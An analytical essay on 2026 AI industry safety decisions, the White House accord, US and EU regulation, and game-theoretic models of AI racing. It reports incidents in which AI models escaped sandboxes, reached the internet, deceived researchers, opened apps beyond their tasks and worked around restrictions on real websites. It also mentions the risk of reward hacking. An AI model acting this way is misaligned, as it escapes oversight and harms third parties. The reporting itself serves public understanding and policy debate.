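In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, the models got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* names this as one of two events that led OpenAI to slow down. The other came on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in hacking.

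OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

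According to the same statement, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools before the escape. It now requires such monitoring for its more capable models, and staff are supposed to stop the work if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI could have taken at least some of these steps earlier, so the August pause is evidence of too little care before the escape as well as restraint after it.

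Astra itself was not delayed for long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the Critical level. By 11 September it was on the market as GPT-6 Astra, at most five weeks after OpenAI had first suspected the danger. This did not necessarily break the rules, which require a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But it was a short time to design, build and test protections for the first model OpenAI had put in that class.

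On 20 September another model, used for internal research, gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It launched two more products, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the first week of the pause, so the pause delayed future models without affecting current sales.

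OpenAI then wrote rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes frontier training with no live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must now pass one review before staff can use it and another before customers can. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. It acknowledges that documentation as rigorous as aviation's or nuclear power's is still an aspiration.

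Standing rules like these are more useful than a pause because the company makes part of the decision before the week in which a rival launches something. But OpenAI is still responsible for enforcing its own rules, and Anthropic's pledge shows how easily a company can rewrite them.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

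OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's deceptive behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites *The New York Times* for the same decision. People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so OpenAI was giving up something customers wanted.

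This is a better example of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model had reached any customer. But the decision came eight days after the September escape, when the company was already under close scrutiny.

The faults were also bad for business. Customers who let a model handle email or purchases don't want it to lie about its work or open apps without permission. OpenAI would have lost some of those customers, so its interests in safety and profit partly coincided. We can't tell from this case what OpenAI would do with a model that is a pleasure to use but also helps a few people build weapons. That would be a harder test, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model.

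Nor was the delay long. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Anthropic cuts the connection, then stops releasing

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and staff use. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

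A Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

Suspending access cost Anthropic little in sales, since it applied to tests and not to products, but it may have limited what the company learned. A model that can reach only imitation websites does no harm to real ones, but its makers learn less about how it will behave once customers connect it to the internet.

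Anthropic made a much more expensive decision in November. On the 10th, it stated in papers for its share sale that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. On the 30th, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

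Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which counts against the view that it had also dropped caution. But the circumstances were unusually favourable for a pause, since it had released Mythos 5.2 about three weeks earlier and gone public eleven days earlier. A company that pauses general release can also still train new models and use them itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slowing down but describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. As of early December 2026, it is too soon to know how long the pause will last or what it will cost.

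### Why the companies stopped

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | What it held up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts a long-running model, July | Failures during staff use | Staff access |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | The Hugging Face escape and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks of some training, and the largest run for longer |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A research model reaches the internet | Eleven days of training and evaluation |
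| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | An October launch |
| Anthropic cuts internet access, October | Claude's actions on real websites | Some internal tests |
| Anthropic pauses general release, November | Safety work lagging behind development | New advanced models, for an unknown time |

Four of these six decisions came after something had gone wrong. Companies in most industries learn from accidents, and these accidents seem to have done little damage. But a company that slows down only after an escape is relying on the first escape being small.

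Counting the known cases on each side can't show whether companies were more often careful than hurried. Companies have good reason to announce a pause, but they don't announce that they dropped a week of tests. The public learned about OpenAI's shorter testing from people who talked to a newspaper, and about the dispute over Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a magazine profile. The details of the pauses come mostly from the companies that made them.

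Safety may not have been the only motive for slowing down. By September, OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). When chips are that scarce, pausing a training run can free some of them to serve paying customers, so a pause can also bring in revenue. Staff had resigned, and former researchers had issued public warnings. Altman told employees he was open to a joint pause with rival developers, although agreement looked difficult.

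TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) links the August slowdown to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. OpenAI also had legal duties by then, and in May it had published an account of how its safety practices fit new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

Better evidence would be a list showing when many models finished training, how long testers had with each, and how close the nearest rival was. If testing time shrank whenever a rival drew near, competition would be the likely cause. No company publishes such a list. Experiments can vary how far behind a competitor is, but their participants don't run AI companies.

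### Does the boom pay for safety?

Defenders of the boom can point out that safety work is expensive and that only rich companies can afford much of it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it watches. Anthropic has built an automated system that searches for ways round its safeguards against biological weapons. The company wanted the system to match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for such flaws, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached that goal in October, almost three months early. A struggling company might well have cut both projects.

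But a boom also makes care more expensive. Suppose a developer has no spare chips and starts monitoring everything its models do. Every 100 units of work then need another 20 for monitoring, so its chips complete only 83 per cent as much work as before, and a rival with the same chips that skips monitoring completes a fifth more. The real loss is smaller because OpenAI's estimate covers only the activity it monitors. Still, when customers are queuing for access, a developer forgoes revenue by using chips for monitoring.

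OpenAI does not seem to have been short of money, since it had closed its largest funding round four months before its models got into Hugging Face. Investment during the boom had funded models that could break out of a sandbox before OpenAI had built one that could hold them. The risk can grow faster than safety spending, even when that spending rises every year.

The other defence is that failure would ruin a company's reputation. Amodei adds that a good reputation attracts staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls the opposite pressure, a commercial race to the bottom, "very real". His account is plausible, because AI researchers are scarce enough to choose between employers, but he is describing his own company's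 strategy and gives no figures.

Concern for reputation protects people only from harm they can notice and trace to a company. It may also tempt companies to keep quiet about accidents, so they deserve more credit for their recent openness.

Investors do not seem to have punished careless behaviour much. Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise in February and held a record share sale in November. OpenAI also raised money that month, after two escapes. But investors also backed OpenAI after it had paused training twice and cancelled a model. Its valuation was lower than it had first sought, but nobody has shown that the delays were the reason. The companies may therefore have more room to wait than their talk of competition suggests.

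## The White House accord and other attempts at common rules for AI

Common rules could let AI companies pause without losing ground to one another, as some mining codes did for miners. In autumn 2026 the leading American developers signed the same safety promises, and OpenAI then proposed common limits on how capable models may become. Neither step gives anyone the power to hold a model back. The European Union already has that power in its own market, and three proposals in Congress would give it to the US government.

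### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains that "Super Intelligence" here just means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump prefers the term, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

Five chief executives signed: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. No Chinese developer took part.

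The text fills about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control and audit that each company should set up:

- Internal controls track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
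- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board hears from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

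A board committee of this kind could be useful. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who had heard those warnings directly from an auditor might have acted on them.

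But the accord has no penalties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but shareholders can read their opinions and false accounts carry legal penalties.

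Several of the practices were not new either. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading developers already had internal controls, and that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past one of them.

The four layers do not slow companies down. They set no minimum testing time and do not require a company to delay releasing a model that tests badly. A company could find a serious fault, report it to the board and release the model while engineers were still fixing it.

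Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

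Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more critical. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording supports him, since the signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The promises may still have some legal effect. A company that told customers about its outside audits and then skipped the audits could face a deception claim, but that claim would address the false statement rather than the unsafe release.

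Smaller developers had a different complaint. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that they were unhappy that the rules resulting from a White House meeting in early August stayed private. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies had met with the White House to discuss how the government would treat frontier models. Even the published accord gave smaller companies reason to worry, because a start-up with twenty employees would notice the cost of an outside audit and a board committee far more than a company the size of Google.

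### A proposal to limit capability

OpenAI took up the question of speed in November. On the 22nd its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal the next day in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On the 30th Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gave up human control.

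In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) sets out Altman and Brockman's two principles for such limits. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want common rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and they noted that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

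They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to tell when a model has reached a limit. The model reads text it did not see in training and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word fragment. If it gives the fragment that comes next a probability of 0.4, its loss on that fragment is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If it gives that fragment a probability of 1, the loss is zero. The model's overall loss, L, is the average over the whole text, and its perplexity is e^L.

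The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some figures from OpenAI's tests on its own unpublished code. At the time of GPT-3.5, the loss was about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

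This measure has advantages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress, while most tests of AI stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. Loss also falls when researchers find better training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. OpenAI also gave up some secrecy to make the proposal. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

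### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must not let recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI, happen without human oversight. But he argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

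His first point follows from how developers train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how well it does so. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a broad index of capability.

Developers could easily game the measure. Suppose they agree to stop at a loss of 0.70, and one developer has a model that scores 0.69 on its private test code. If the developer switches to messier, less predictable code, the same model might score 0.72 and appear to be within the limit. Even honest developers could not compare their results, since each tests on its own code.

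Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is more serious, because it suggests that a limit could make AI less safe. A model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them by cheating or hiding its mistakes. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would have a stronger reason to rely on this kind of training. They could also work on better training methods while they waited, then make a large jump when the limit loosened.

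Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would slow progress, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of these downloadable models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, so a safety team with two years to catch up at today's pace of AI progress would get about four. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to those companies, and they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning once a limit blocked the alternative.

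These objections apply more to using perplexity alone than to limits in general. In Kaplan's summary, Pachocki wanted to base the limits on "loss and other measurements", and testing what the finished model can do would catch gains from reinforcement learning. Enforcement is the larger gap. Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for the first limit, name anyone to check it, or explain what would happen to a developer that broke it. However, The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

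### Could competitors legally agree to stop?

A deal of this kind could also violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are usually hostile to agreements among competitors to sell less or to delay new products, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim looks weak because executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it, and the US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar conduct by competitors is not enough to support such a suit. A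 signed deal to stop at a given loss would be much easier to challenge in court.

Safety might not be a good defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding because it thought low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and said the argument should be made to Congress. White House approval would not necessarily help either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court ruled against oil companies that argued federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise prices.

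Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of talks. Companies run little legal risk when they exchange test methods or warn one another about accidents, because they can still compete as hard as before. Discussing how long to hold back their products carries far more legal risk.

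The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky because companies could use safety talks as cover for fixing prices. With guidance, companies would know which talks regulators won't challenge, but customers could still sue, as they did in September.

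Each company could avoid the problem by adopting the same limit on its own, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan. But any of them could later drop it, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A law that stopped everyone at the same point would solve both problems.

### Laws already in force

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act exactly a year before the accord, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It places the heaviest duties on developers above the 10²⁶-operation threshold whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

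This law makes a company's own safety plan enforceable. The company can still rewrite the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The law gives no one the power to stop a release.

It may also miss some important models. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. California does not count a model below that line as a frontier model, so its developer does not have to publish the report required for a new frontier model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other ways of improving their models.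 He was right about the thresholds, but OpenAI's falling loss does not support his suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation if they are capable enough. Developers of models above the threshold must test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

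The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its first-half pace for the whole of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $1 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a company doesn't need permission to release a model, and the Act largely exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

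Meta's record suggests that companies care about the difference between a promise and a law. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they are complying with the AI Act. It still had to comply with the Act. Fourteen months later it signed the White House accord, which no one can enforce.

### Three proposals in Congress

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal system that would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). By December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

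Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The company would have to wait for the regulator to decide, whereas under a power to block, it could release the model if the regulator didn't act in time. Congress put California's hydraulic miners under a similar permit system in 1893.

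The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see training accidents that no customer would notice. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a reason to be careful even where the regulator had written no rule.

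| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Only the company itself |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | Nobody named |
| California's law | In force since January 2026 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission, within the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | A Commerce Department regulator |
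| MONITOR Act | Not passed | The same, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months | The same |

None of the three proposals has a starting date until Congress passes it. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028. By comparison, OpenAI began selling Astra within weeks of first suspecting that it was critically dangerous.

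### Miners' rules and a state's rules

As with a mining code, the people the accord restrains helped to write it. Latecomers could vote at miners' meetings if the majority accepted them, but small AI developers have no vote on the standards that the six signatories will draw up when they meet.

Mining codes were also easier to enforce. Miners without good ground had a reason to check whether others were following the rules, because they could jump the claims of those who weren't. An AI company that discovers a rival has skipped an audit gains very little, and may not want its own audits questioned. The Klondike police didn't depend on rivals to report one another, because they could turn travellers back at the passes. Of the American proposals, Schiff's comes closest to this approach, since every advanced model would have to go through the same checkpoint.

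The accord addresses harm to outsiders better than the mining codes did, since it expressly covers hacking and biological dangers, whose victims would mostly be outsiders. But those victims cannot enforce it. They would have to sue under ordinary law and would usually need to prove that the developer had been careless. The accord might help them a little, because a company that had skipped checks it had agreed to would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

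Government rules do not automatically protect everyone either. Canada kept travellers from drowning in the rapids, but it also gave miners the creeks on Hän land without a treaty. Most people whom an American model could harm live outside the United States and cannot vote for Congress. The European Commission can take a model off the market only in Europe.

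## Models and experiments on racing and safety

How much AI companies need common rules depends on what they would do without them. Economists have modeled developers who can gain speed by taking less care, and in a recent experiment 338 people played a simple version of such a race for money. In most of the models, competition makes developers less careful than they would all prefer to be. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions, and the models disagree about whether more rivals make it worse.

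### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two AI developers compete for a prize worth 1, such as a dominant position in the market. If both are careful, each wins half the time. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival wins 75 per cent of the time. But a winner that cut corners has a 20 per cent chance of an accident that destroys the prize.

A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival has a 0.75 chance of winning and a 0.8 chance of keeping the prize if it wins, so on average it gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 of the prize. That is more than the 0.50 it would get if both were careful. If both cut corners, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A developer that stays careful while its rival cuts corners gets only 0.25.

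| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Developer cuts corners | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so they both end up with 0.40 instead of 0.50, even though neither has misjudged the risk.

The temptation to cut corners ends if accidents are likely enough. Let p be the chance of an accident. Against a careful rival, cutting corners is worth 0.75(1 − p), which is less than the 0.50 from being careful once p is more than a third. Against a careless rival, it is worth 0.50(1 − p), which is less than the 0.25 from being careful only once p is more than a half. When the risk is between a third and a half, each developer does best by doing whatever the other does. A joint promise to be careful would then hold because neither developer would gain by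 breaking it, whereas at risks below a third either would.

Making developers pay for accidents has a similar effect. At a 20 per cent risk, a developer that cuts corners against a careful rival has an accident 15 per cent of the time, so damages of two-thirds of the prize would cancel its gain of 0.10. Against a careless rival, they would have to be one and a half times the prize. Keeping two developers careful therefore takes smaller damages than making them careful again once they have started racing.

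The model so far assumes that an accident hurts only the winner, but an AI catastrophe could ruin both companies. If one careless developer is enough to expose both to the 20 per cent risk, and a second adds nothing to it, staying careful against a careless rival is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, while cutting corners is still worth 0.40. A developer with a careless rival faces the same risk whether or not it is careful, so it gains nothing from care, however high the risk is.

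In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds the same trap with any number of developers. Each chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted version sets the risk for everyone. If the others have dropped all restrictions, a developer that keeps some lowers its chance of winning without making anybody safer. More careful outcomes can also last if the risk rises steeply enough as restrictions loosen, but the developer that cares most about winning determines which of these outcomes can last.

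### From patent races to AI races

Economists studied races between inventors long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In models that Glenn Loury and others published around 1980, each firm decides once how much to spend on research, and the pace of invention depends on how many firms there are. Later models let firms watch one another's progress, so that a firm that falls behind may give up or leapfrog the leader. In all these models, racing can waste money through rent dissipation, but the research endangers nobody. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace this history in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and point out that these models leave out the possibility of a disaster that hits all the firms at once.

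*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013, published in a journal in 2016), models a race to build AI that could end in disaster. It assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that every team badly wants to finish first. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model and suggests that enmity might be low because a disaster could damage the wider economy, which the losing firms also care about.

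In a simple example, two teams consider losing the race as bad as a disaster. One has a capability of 0.7 and the other 0.5, and precautions of 1 would make the AI completely safe. The weaker team drops all its precautions to stay in the race, so its score is 0.5. The stronger team can take precautions of just under 0.2 and still score above 0.5, which wins the race but leaves about an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If its lead in capability were 0.4, the chance would be about 60 per cent.

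In the *Racing to the precipice* model, adding teams or enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the other teams can also increase it. A team that learns it has a close rival has a reason to drop precautions. One that learns it is far ahead can take more of them, but on balance the teams are safer when they know less.

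The assumption of a single decisive winner has not matched the AI market so far. It would become more realistic if AI began improving itself so fast that a lead of a few months became permanent.

### Whether companies can see each other slow down

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its precautions once. A team can use what it learns about its rivals only to adjust its own precautions, and it cannot respond later if they break a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits.

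Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when the leading firm holds back to let safety research keep up. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot. At intermediate risk, either pacing or racing can last, much as in the invented game when the accident risk is between a third and a half.

The thresholds come from comparing the danger with the growth a firm would give up by slowing down. Full speed is 1, and safety research moves at speed g. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard, roughly the rate at which disasters strike, is below this amount, both firms earn more by racing. A firm that slowed down while its rival raced would give up growth of (1 − g)α, so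 a firm keeps racing until the hazard exceeds that larger figure.

In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is equivalent to 0.9. Per unit of current profit, racing is worth 0.345 to each firm, while two level firms that pace together would each get 0.400 by the paper's formula. But a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, gets only 0.340. Both firms would therefore be better off if they paced together, but neither gains by slowing down alone.

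When the risk is low, the firms in this model have no dilemma, because they prefer racing even if they could agree to stop. In that case, an agreement among the firms would not help people outside them. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can work on a model for months, and build up a lead, before its rival finds out and responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. Anthropic's pause in November covered only general release, so OpenAI cannot tell from it whether Anthropic has slowed down.

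In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If they learn of each other's stops too slowly, or have too little trust that the other would ever stop, both may continue until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that to happen.

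The paper quotes two AI executives who seem to want to stop only if others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

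### Do more rivals make it worse?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI is AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety.

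When enough firms compete, each one races even though it expects to lose by it. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 30. Each of five equal firms can expect to gain 10 × 0.8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 from the prize and lose 6 from the catastrophe, a net loss of 4.4. But a firm that drops out while the other four carry on just as dangerously still expects to lose 6, which is worse. Asked why firms would race in that position, Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school: "Because other firms are racing." This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on it, so their warnings may be sincere.

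In the model, a boom that gives each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If there are few firms, the extra money can also make the outcome safer, because they spend part of it on safety, but if there are many, it makes the outcome more dangerous.

Polborn's earlier paper finds the opposite, with two rivals as the worst case. When many developers compete, a small increase in one developer's strength is less likely to change who wins. In his formula, the benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This fraction is 0.25 for two developers, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten. With more developers, each has a smaller expected prize to lose in a catastrophe, but this matters less if the catastrophe is much worse than losing the race.

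In the earlier model, an extra company adds no danger unless it is the least careful, while in the later one it pushes the whole industry towards speed. Nobody has measured which model better fits AI, so the two models are a poor basis for either merging AI companies or breaking them up.

Competition can also slow deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experience instead of taking the risk itself. They find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. That is worrying for frontier AI, where the leading developers use much the same methods.

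### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much difference a common rule would make. His model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their compute to use for making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest.

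Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes each later stage less dangerous. Going slowly therefore reduces the risk at each stage, though it also means spending more months with models that might escape control. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge reduces risk much more than the extra months increase it.

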